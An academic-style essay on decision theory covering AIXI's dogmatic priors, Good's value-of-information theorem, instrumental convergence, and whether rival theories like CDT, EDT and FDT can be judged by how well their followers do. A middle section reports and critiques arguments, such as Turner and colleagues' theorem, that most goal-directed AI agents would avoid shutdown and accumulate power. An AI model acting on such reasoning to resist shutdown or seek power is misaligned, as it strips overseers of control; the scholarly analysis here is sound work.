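One could try to avoid choosing E by including every environment that a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns from rewards, does roughly this. Its prior gives each environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, but it looked like a standard that real agents could approximate.

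The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the choice of *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice matters little for prediction, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for action. A predictor sees the next item in a sequence whatever it predicted, but an agent never sees what would have followed from the actions it didn't take.

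The main example is a *dogmatic prior*, which can be built for any computable policy. It gives a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a slot machine's left lever always gives a reward of 0.1 and its right lever always gives 1. If the policy is to pull the left lever, AIXI might be 99% confident that pulling the right one would end all rewards. It then values switching to the right lever at no more than about 0.01 a pull, so it keeps pulling the left one. Those pulls give it no evidence about the right lever, so it never corrects its belief.

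By a similar construction, AIXI can end up predicting only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half. Leike and Hutter also consider a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. AIXI gets the top score if it and the measure use the same machine, but with a different machine its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, a result they summarise as "Some AIXIs are stupid". With some machines, a policy of doing nothing gets very nearly the top score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

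Dominance can't rule out foolish policies either. For any two policies that act differently at some point, some computable environment rewards the first one's action forever and punishes the other's. Leike and Hutter conclude that no policy is dominated across all computable environments, so being undominated doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude as contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. One could instead require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine each be able to simulate the other with a short program, but choosing the reference machine raises the same problem. This requirement may not exclude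 much, either, because a machine whose prior is as dogmatic as the one in the slot-machine example needs only about seven extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine.

So AIXI's designer has to choose a machine rather than environments, although AIXI was supposed to provide a P that nobody had to choose. This isn't a flaw in expected utility itself. Given its prior, AIXI is correct to avoid the right-hand lever, just as f was correct to return the roulette bet for a tenant who was certain of winning.

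A partial remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp also explores, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. But to do this, it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by entering an inescapable trap, since doing nothing might then be the best policy left. A more cautious agent would avoid such actions, but it would need a prior that correctly identified the dangerous ones.

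## What can be recommended without knowing the goal

Suppose we know an agent's credences and options but not her goals. Hardly any option is best for every goal, but f might still rule some options out, or favour some for most goals. How much f can do without U depends on what goals can be about.

If a goal can rank whole histories, including what the agent does at each moment, then no action can be ruled out without knowing the goal. For any option a, there is a goal that gives utility 1 to every history in which the agent does a and 0 to every other history. Under that goal, a has an expected utility of 1 and every alternative has 0. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* proves this for what it calls "grand world" decisions, in which every possible outcome records which option the agent took. Infinitely many utility functions favor a in this way, since any two numbers could replace 1 and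 0 as long as the first is larger.

Any sequence of actions is likewise optimal for an agent with the right goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. It maximises expected utility if its utility is 1 for doing whatever it does. As with the redescription of outcomes, we can use f to recommend actions without knowing the goal only if we limit which differences a goal can depend on.

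### Goals that concern only outcomes

A natural limit is to let goals concern only outcomes that several options could produce. Suppose a travel agent has to book a bus for a stranger. One bus goes to the mountains, another goes to the sea, and a third is a mystery tour, equally likely to go to either. The three options lead to the sea with probabilities 0, 1 and 0.5.

The mystery tour's expected utility is halfway between the utility of the mountains and that of the sea. The average of two numbers is never greater than both, so the mystery tour is never strictly best, and it ties for best only if the stranger is indifferent between the two places. The travel agent can therefore rule it out without asking the stranger's preference. Comparing the buses in pairs would not have shown this, because the mystery tour is better than the mountain bus for someone who prefers the sea and better than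 the sea bus for someone who prefers the mountains.

A lottery over finitely many outcomes is a list of probabilities, so we can treat it as a point in space. The *convex hull* of some lotteries contains those lotteries and every lottery one could make by choosing among them at random. In general, if the agent has finitely many options, an option is uniquely best for some utility function exactly when its lottery lies outside the convex hull of the other options' lotteries.

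To prove this, first suppose that an option's lottery L is inside the hull. Then L is a weighted average of the other lotteries, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and

EU(L) = Σ wᵢ · EU(Lᵢ)

This can't be greater than the highest EU(Lᵢ), so some other option is at least as good. Now suppose L is outside the hull. By a standard theorem of geometry, a flat surface then separates L from the hull. The equation of a flat surface has the form Σ p(x) · u(x) = c, with one number u(x) for each outcome x. If we use these numbers as utilities, changing all their signs if necessary, L has a higher expected utility than every other option.

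With more outcomes, a mixed option can be the best one for some goals. For example, a bus with a 40% chance of going to the sea, 40% to the mountains and 20% to a desert is best for a stranger who badly wants to see the desert. If the company adds a bus that always goes to the desert, the mixed one is inside the hull again and the travel agent can ignore it.

The proof relies on expected utility. Suppose someone follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = √p, which gives extra weight to unlikely gains. She values a 25% chance of 2 units at √0.25 × 2 = 1, the same as a certain 1. But she values a coin toss between these two prospects at √0.625 + √0.125, or about 1.14, so she strictly prefers the coin toss to either one. The result also fails for a traveller who enjoys surprises, because she cares how she reaches the sea as well as about being there.

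### Free information

The best-known advice said to hold for every goal is to gather information before acting, provided that the information is free. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, later published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990).

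Suppose an agent can choose now, or can first learn the answer to some question and then choose from the same options. Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of option a given the answer e. The values of her two plans are

Choose now: maxₐ Σ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Learn first: Σ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e)

Let a\* be the option she would choose now. Whatever answer she gets, a\* is still available, so the option she then picks is at least as good as a\* given that answer. This is true for every answer, so it is true on average, and learning first is at least as good as choosing now. The proof does not depend on what U is. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. The government can do at least as well this way as with a single national regime, because it could always set the same regime everywhere.

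Suppose someone can bet on a horse that has a 60% chance of winning. They gain 1 if the horse wins and lose 1 if it doesn't.

| | Horse wins (0.6) | Horse loses (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet now | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the result, then decide | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Free information raises her expectation from 0.2 to 0.6. It also helps someone with the opposite goal, who wants to lose money. He wouldn't bet without the information, but with it he bets only when the horse will lose, which raises his expectation from 0 to 0.4.

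A fallible tip can help too. Suppose a tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse wins 80% of the time after such a forecast and 40% otherwise. The first gambler bets only if the tipster forecasts a win, so her expected gain is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. If the two figures were 65% and 55%, she would bet whatever the tipster said, so the tip would be worth nothing.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

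1. Looking costs no money, time or opportunities.
2. Looking doesn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
3. The agent is certain that she will revise her credences correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms contrasts her with a "compulsive loser", who learns the truth and then picks the worst option.
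4. Her choices are not evidence about the states. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gallow describes, a predictor has given an agent 100 paperclips if it forecast that she would later hand one back. Under EDT, she would refuse to hand one back if she had heard the forecast, and the predictor would have foreseen this and given her none. So she pays 90 paperclips not to hear it, and ends up with 9.
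5. The possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, which an observer can judge only to within one place. If it points to 52, she learns that the number is 51, 52 or 53 and becomes two-thirds confident that it is odd. Every glance misleads her in this way, so she will pay 60 cents for a $1 bet that is certain to lose.
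6. Her credences and utilities are precise. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't extend to imprecise ones under plausible decision rules.
7. She doesn't care how much she knows.

The last assumption matters most here, because it restricts her goals. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz discusses someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who could first read a summary of the novel that names the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her with its suspense and 3 without it, and the biography is worth 6. If she skips the summary, she reads the novel and gets 10. If she reads the summary, she switches to the biography and gets 6. She is therefore right to refuse the summary, even though the information is free.

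Gregory Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply, which is that information in such cases only seems free. The summary isn't free because it takes away the suspense. This reply saves the theorem, but we then have to know what someone wants before we can tell whether information is free for her. If we don't know her goal, we can say at most that she should look unless she minds knowing or one of the other assumptions fails.

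### What is best for most goals

Most options are best for some goals and bad for others, so theorists have also asked what is best for *most* goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that certain means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This *instrumental convergence* thesis plays a large part in arguments that advanced AI systems might try to take power from humans.

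Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one prize, and the right door to a choice of three others. We know nothing about her tastes, so we draw her utilities for the four prizes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so her favourite is behind the right door with probability 3/4.

Gallow applies the same reasoning to a game in which an agent is offered a different prize each day until she takes one. With twenty prizes and a randomly chosen goal, waiting on the first day is best 95% of the time. The reasoning can also favour keeping one's present goals. Suppose an agent can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be sure to choose the first prize. Even if she cares about the change itself, keeping her desires is best two times in three, because she keeps them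 in two of the three possible histories.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward for each state it visits, though later rewards may count for less. They fix a set of rewards and consider every way of shuffling them among the states. Suppose one move allows every pattern of future visits that another move allows, after some relabelling of states, and perhaps more. If the agent can reach the states behind each move only by making that move, then at least as many shuffles favour the first move as favour the second.

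If a shuffle favours the move with fewer possibilities, swapping the reward of each state behind that move with the reward of the corresponding state behind the other move produces a shuffle that favours the move with more possibilities. No two shuffles turn into the same one, so at least as many shuffles favour the move with more possibilities as favour the move with fewer.

Suppose an agent can shut down forever or stay forever in either of two rooms, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. If the rewards for the three states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, shutting down is best in two of the six orders. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with most reward functions would avoid shutdown in environments like this. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

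### How much depends on the distribution

These results depend on counting goals, and the count depends on how we divide the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states, the two rooms remain, and rewards are assigned at random, the best state will be in Dreamland eight times in ten. The theorem that seemed to show that most agents would avoid shutdown now shows that most would go to Dreamland.

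A defender could accept this conclusion, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. A more plausible answer is that a sensible agent would regard the eight states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If eight ways of counting sheep shouldn't count as eight separate states, a defender has to explain why two rooms should count as two. The doors raise the same problem. If the three prizes behind the right door are mugs that differ only in colour, most people's favourite is about as likely to be behind the left door as the right.

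Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them. Most shuffles of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but this doesn't affect what the agent does. It matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the shuffled values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But Turner and colleagues also think it may be hard to find one that avoids the problem.

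Gallow chooses goals at random in a different way and gets different results. This method assumes that the utilities of different histories are independent, and that each has a symmetric distribution with the same mean. In a single decision between two options, each is then equally likely to be the better one for a random goal. With three or more options, those that leave less to chance are more likely to be best, at least if the utilities are normally distributed.

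The three buses illustrate this bias. If the stranger cares only about where she ends up, the mystery tour is never strictly best. If she might also care about which bus took her there, there are four possible histories, because the mystery tour could go to either place. The mystery tour's expected utility is then the average of two independent draws, which tends to be less extreme than a single draw. It is best about 30% of the time, and the other two buses are each best about 35% of the time. The mystery tour's chance of being best therefore depends on what we assume goals can be about.

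Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, but this need not make an agent protect itself. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice again each time it survives. Roulette leads to many more possible plans, so a random goal over histories is more likely to favour playing at least once. Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but only weakly supports the claim that superintelligent machines would be disastrous by default. In comments on a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that objections should target how the argument distributes probabilities over desires.

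Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to assume as little as possible about the distribution over utility functions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of utility functions, and give zero probability to complete indifference. On Tarsney's definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it makes a larger set of lotteries available. If it offers every lottery the other does and more, an agent whose utility function is drawn from this distribution is strictly more likely to choose it.

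The proof uses the same geometry as the convex hull result. An extra lottery outside the old set is uniquely best for some utility function and for all those close enough to it, and these utility functions together have positive probability. Agents with other goals lose nothing, because everything in the old set is still available. Free information is one example of adding options while keeping the old ones, since an informed agent can ignore what it has learned. Survival is another, if a living agent can produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

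But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what random agents will choose under every distribution that meets the three conditions. With four outcomes, the proof uses a choice such as whether to rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or to raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

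| Agent's utilities | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the other three 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the other three 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that dislikes only one of the four outcomes wants to rule it out, while an agent that likes only one wants to make it more likely. A distribution over goals can consist almost entirely of either kind and still treat the four outcomes alike, by choosing the exceptional outcome at random. If nearly all goals are of the first kind, nearly all agents will rule an outcome out, and if nearly all are of the second kind, nearly all agents will make one more likely. Assuming that the outcomes are alike is therefore not enough to predict an agent's choice.

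Even in the simple case of the two doors, the distribution of utilities matters if opening a door lowers utility. Suppose the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and opening the right door lowers utility by 0.25. The chance that it is the better door then drops from 75% to about 50%. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would help a person achieve many of their aims but may not be worth the time and the risk of failure.

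Tarsney thinks the results are more informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. For almost any goal, such power is worth a large sacrifice, unless the agent's prospects are already very good without it. This seems right, but most decisions don't offer a good chance of such power.

Even a reliable claim about which action serves most goals is more useful for predicting agents than for advising them. An agent who knows that she wants the prize behind the left door has no reason to go right just because most people would. Someone choosing for a stranger might use such a claim, but she would also need to know how much is at stake for each possible goal, because a door that is slightly better for three strangers in four could be disastrous for the fourth.

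### Goals about one's own reasoning

The hull result and Good's theorem both set aside people who care about how they reach an outcome, including how they decide. Suppose a woman settles every important choice by drawing one of two pebbles from a bag, a ritual her grandmother taught her. She is choosing between two flats worth 10 and 6 to her, and using the ritual is worth another 5. She gets 10 if she compares the flats and takes the better one, but can expect 8 + 5 = 13 if she draws a pebble.

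If A contains only "take the first flat" and "take the second flat", f returns the first flat. It returns the right answer, the ritual, only when A also contains ways of deciding and the outcomes record which one she used. She may not be able to work this out for herself without spoiling the ritual, but a friend could, so the example is compatible with f as a criterion of rightness. It also shows that no single decision procedure serves everyone equally well. A comment on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a forum post by Rohin Shah, gives a more extreme example, a desire to avoid all planning ahead and act at random.

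Theorists who want firm predictions have good reason to exclude such desires from U, because these desires can make almost any behaviour optimal. If people can value any way of deciding for its own sake, f cannot rule out deciding by pebbles, horoscope or twitching. If U excludes such desires, the travel agent can cross off the mystery tour, and the reader of crime novels should accept the summary.

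But many of these desires are ordinary. People want to choose their own spouses, even if a matchmaker would choose better, and they want to learn a mystery novel's solution by reading the book. A function that ignored these wishes would give them bad advice, and it would no longer be the same function for every goal. Tarsney suggests that such preferences may weaken claims about all goals more than claims about most goals. If we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it.

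It seems best to let these desires into U and accept that f then recommends less when U is unknown. But at least one kind of goal has to stay out. Suppose a contrary man gets 1 unit of utility from choosing an option that f does not return, and he also likes the left-hand option 0.1 more than the right-hand one:

| What f returns | Value of left | Value of right | What f should return |
|---|---|---|---|
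| Left | 0.1 | 1 | Right |
| Right | 1.1 | 0 | Left |
| Both | 0.1 | 0 | Left |
| Neither | 1.1 | 1 | Left |

This man's utilities depend on what f returns in a way that makes every possible answer wrong, so f cannot be defined for him. The woman with the pebbles, by contrast, only has to have drawn one from the bag.

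## Judging rival decision theories by how well agents do

CDT, EDT and FDT all require an agent to maximise expected utility, but they differ on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker. If rationality is winning, we should be able to settle the disagreement by checking which theory's followers win. This looks easy in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", because one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000.

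### The argument from riches

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two people who face the problem once a month for years. Eva follows EDT and takes one box, and Casey follows CDT and takes both. The simplest argument for Eva is that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that the rational option is always the one with the highest expected return. But "expected return" here just means expected utility as EDT defines it, so the argument assumes that EDT is true. Wells thinks it works better as an inference to the best explanation:

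1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT's advice in this problem is rational and CDT's is irrational.
3. So EDT's advice in this problem is rational and CDT's is irrational.

The first premise follows from the predictor's accuracy, so nobody disputes it. Causal decision theorists reject the second. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that the predictor rewards irrationality in advance, and Lewis later agreed. Casey's opaque box was empty before he chose, so he took all the money available to him. Eva is richer because she had $1,001,000 available to her, even though she left $1,000 of it behind.

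Wells supports this reply with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Every month Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box, while Green, who doesn't, takes both. Blue gets much richer than Green, but she would be richer still if she took both boxes, and nobody would conclude from her wealth that she chooses well. Newcomb's predictor might similarly use a brain scan to look for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. According to Wells, that property would explain Eva's wealth in the same way that blue eyes explain Blue's.

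The analogy is imperfect because Blue would still have blue eyes if she made decisions differently, but Eva might not still have the neural property. Wells can correctly answer that the scan is over by the time Eva chooses, so she can't change its result. But a one-boxer will say that we should be comparing ways of deciding, and that the scan detected Eva's way of deciding.

Yudkowsky's proposed test for such cases is that a rational agent should never envy someone else's mere choice. Green can reasonably envy Blue's eyes, which he couldn't have chosen to have. Casey seems to envy only Eva's choice to take one box, which he was free to make too, and the predictor rewards one-boxers however they reach their choice. Casey can answer that he envies her full box, since he would have gone home with nothing if he had taken only his own opaque box. Whether he passes the test depends on what he would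 have got by choosing differently, which CDT and FDT disagree about.

### Changing the act or changing the theory

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces the disagreement to a choice about how to design an experiment. Greene thinks decision theorists should run thought experiments the way a pharmacist tests a treatment, by varying it, controlling for everything else and measuring the effect. In Newcomb's problem, they can vary either the act or the decision theory. To test the act, they hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, and anyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than if she had taken only the opaque one. To test the theory, they give different people different theories before the predictor examines them. Most people with a one-boxing theory then get the $1 million, unlike most people with a two-boxing theory.

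An evidentialist would run the experiment without controlling for the prediction and compare the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. Greene notes that this comparison measures a correlation rather than an effect.

Greene favours testing decision theories by how well the agents who follow them do, and calls theories that do well "success-first". In 1986 David Gauthier had already proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other disposition. EDT does not meet this standard, because its followers take both boxes when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, so they usually find the large one empty.

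Greene finds support in the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory favours neither word, so players who follow the theory should match half the time. But most people say "heads", and they match far more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is a rational one, whatever its rationale. This is a good reason to care about results, but it doesn't help us choose between Greene's two experiments, because when most people say "heads", saying "heads" is also the *act* that does best.

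The prisoner's dilemma with a twin shows how much depends on what we vary. In the version in Schwarz, *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone, who will reason in exactly the same way. Each goes to prison for five years if both confess and for one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Suppose we could replace the program that one or both of them use to decide:

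| Twinky's new program | Clone still stays silent | Clone still confesses | Clone gets the same new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 year | 10 years | 1 year |
| Confess | Free | 5 years | 5 years |

If we replace only Twinky's program, confessing is better for her whatever the clone does, but if we replace both programs, staying silent is better. A defender of FDT will say that replacing only one program changes the problem, because the prisoners are no longer twins. A causal decision theorist will say that Twinky can't replace her clone's program, so the last column describes something she can't bring about. Both would advise a company about to install one program in both prisoners to install one that stays silent. This is the right choice even under CDT, because the installation would cause both choices.

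Schwarz points out that a designer can also make agents more successful by changing what they care about. If Twinky minded her clone's time in prison as much as her own, staying silent would be at least as good as confessing, whatever the clone did, and a CDT agent would stay silent. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it changes U and leaves f alone, so we can't use it to decide which f is right for a selfish prisoner.

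### Equal opportunities

Wells thinks wealth can be relevant to rationality, provided the people we compare have had the same opportunities. Suppose that each month a fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill that whoever takes the box must pay. Watson takes it for free and gains $1,000 a month on average. Dudley insists on paying $3,000 for it and loses $2,000 a month on average. They face the same odds, so the best explanation of the difference is that Dudley chooses badly.

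Wells then adds a predictor and a light to this case, without changing how the contents of the box are determined. After the coin toss, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box or take it for free. He turns the light on if the box contains the cheque and he forecast "free", and turns it off if the box contains the bill and he forecast "buy". Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the light at no cost before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

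Assume that the forecasts are always right. If Eva looks and sees that the light is on, then buying the box would be conclusive evidence that it contains the cheque. Taking it for free would leave a one in three chance that it contains the bill. Her expected returns under EDT are as follows:

| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

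If Eva looked at the light, she would buy the box whatever she saw. But before she looks, she knows that buying can't improve the contents and will cost her $3,000. So she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. Casey looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. Eva can't complain that Casey had better opportunities, because a fair coin flip determined what was in each of their boxes.

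This argument is much better than the original, since it is hard to see what besides her decision theory could explain Eva's losses. But it doesn't show that CDT is right. An FDT agent would also take the box for free, because its contents don't depend on a forecast of her choice, and she would do as well as Casey. Eva might also blame her losses on being unable to commit to taking the box for free once she has looked. Many causal decision theorists want to make the same excuse for the hitchhiker who dies in the desert, so they can't easily reject it here.

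In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) describe a case in which no later choice is at stake. Captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to release John or torture him. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is green 90% of the time if they are going to release him and red 90% of the time if they are going to torture him. Whenever it is red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too. They erase his memory after each round, and he is sure he would make the same choice every time he saw a red light.

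John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he is someone who does, the light may be red only because he has already rigged it, so his confidence should be somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, although the coin has already landed and paying only makes the light less informative. Half of those who pay will be tortured, as will half of those who don't, and those who pay will also be poorer. CDT and FDT both recommend not paying. The case's weak point is that philosophers disagree about what someone should believe after losing their memory. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that on one view, the Relevance Limiting Thesis, paying wouldn't lower John's confidence.

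### Selling empty boxes to causal decision theorists

Following CDT can also lose an agent money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and such predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys therefore has only a 25% chance of containing the money, and he can expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. Under CDT he should still buy a box, whereas under EDT and FDT he should buy neither.

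Under CDT, the buyer treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. He thinks box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is ½ or more. The expected profit on that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he will think it 75% likely that the box is empty.

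A second offer turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He knows he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him $0.25, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Eva was in much the same position when she paid $2,000 to avoid a choice she expected to get wrong.

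One reply in defence of CDT is that a competent follower would be unpredictable, but the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. If her predictions are right 60% of the time, she can put $2.40 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will still expect a profit of at least $0.20, and the seller will make an average of $0.04 per sale. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

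The buyer could protect himself against the original scheme by tossing a coin to choose a box. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to do this, since he would consider it only if the boxes already seemed equally good. A seller who could see him tossing a coin could also respond by emptying both boxes.

A causal decision theorist might instead turn Wells's point about opportunities against someone who never buys a box, arguing that he wastes an excellent opportunity. He usually leaves behind two boxes with $3 in each, because the seller predicted that he would buy neither. This argument is consistent with the usual defence of two-boxing, but it is harder to accept here. Casey at least goes home from Newcomb's problem with $1,000, while the buyer keeps losing money that he could have kept by doing nothing.

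### No agreed metric

Oesterheld has argued that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even within a single problem, and that choosing a metric is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory. Running an experiment and comparing the agents' utility wouldn't help, as the termite problem shows. In that problem, the blackmail letter reaches only agents who would pay and have no termites, or who would refuse and have termites.

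Suppose we recruit 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and half of each group has termites. Among the payers, the 500 without termites get a letter and pay $1,000 each, while the 500 with termites get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each. Among the refusers, the 500 with termites get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, and the rest lose nothing.

| | Average over everyone | Average over people who get a letter |
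|---|---|---|
| Would pay | −$500,500 | −$1,000 |
| Would refuse | −$500,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Everyone can agree on these figures. A defender of EDT will say that someone holding a letter should look at the people who got one, and that the payers among them did far better. A defender of CDT or FDT will reply that this only compares people with sound houses to people with infested ones. We can't determine from the experiment which average to use.

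How well FDT does also depends on which people we count. Schwarz imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion and could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Among people who have already been threatened, followers of CDT pay the dollar, while followers of FDT refuse and are ruined. If we also count people who were never threatened, followers of FDT may do better, because blackmailers tend to leave them alone. Schwarz prefers to compare theories across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, and says that selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test, but admits to having no proof that it is the better test.

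MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which the question is most acute. The last person in the universe has to take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions and has left a note saying that the bomb is in the left box. Under FDT she should still take the left box, because if her decision procedure had returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there and she would have saved $100.

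MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain what each option will bring to take the best one. FDT violates this principle here, and so does anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay at the cash machine. Demski replies that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶, because that policy so rarely leads to the bomb. Demski adds that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to be in it.

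MacAskill objects to judging an agent's choices by her earlier credences. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her earlier credences, MacAskill says, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that the best policy by those credences was to eat whichever she turned out to prefer. This answers the sandwich case but not the bomb case, where the best policy and the best act differ.

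Everyday experience isn't a better test. As *Decision Theory Anti-realism* observes, comparing outcomes seems a clear criterion only because the different ways of understanding a choice rarely matter in ordinary life. Clifton and DiGiovanni add that a method's past success is a reason to trust it only if we believe that whatever made it work before is still present. Someone who has done well for forty years by following CDT has probably never met a reliable predictor, so her record is weak evidence about what to do when she meets one.

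### No agent wins everywhere

Even with an agreed metric, no agent could come first in every problem. King shows this in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* with a symmetrical ultimatum game. Two players each ask for a whole number of dollars, at least one. If the requests total $10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, they both get nothing.

Suppose the opponent follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories that includes FDT. Two LDT players reason the same way and split the money, so neither can average more than $5. A rock with "$9" painted on it does better, because an LDT player who faces it can get $1 by asking for $1 and nothing by asking for more. An LDT player would gain nothing by turning herself into such a rock, because her opponent would know she had done it to get $9 and would refuse to give in.

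The argument applies to any agent X, whatever theory it follows:

- If X always asks for $1 against the $9 rock, consider the problem of playing against X. X itself averages at most $5 in this problem, by symmetry, and the rock gets $9.
- If X sometimes asks for more than $1 against the $9 rock, consider the problem of playing against that rock. X averages less than $1, and a rock with "$1" painted on it gets $1.

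Some defenders of LDT reply that a sensible player would randomise. She could give in to the $9 rock 55% of the time, so that the rock would average $4.95 and demanding $9 wouldn't be profitable. That protects her from players who choose to be greedy. But against a rock that nobody made to exploit her, she averages only $0.55 when she could have had $1 by always giving in, so King's second case applies to her.

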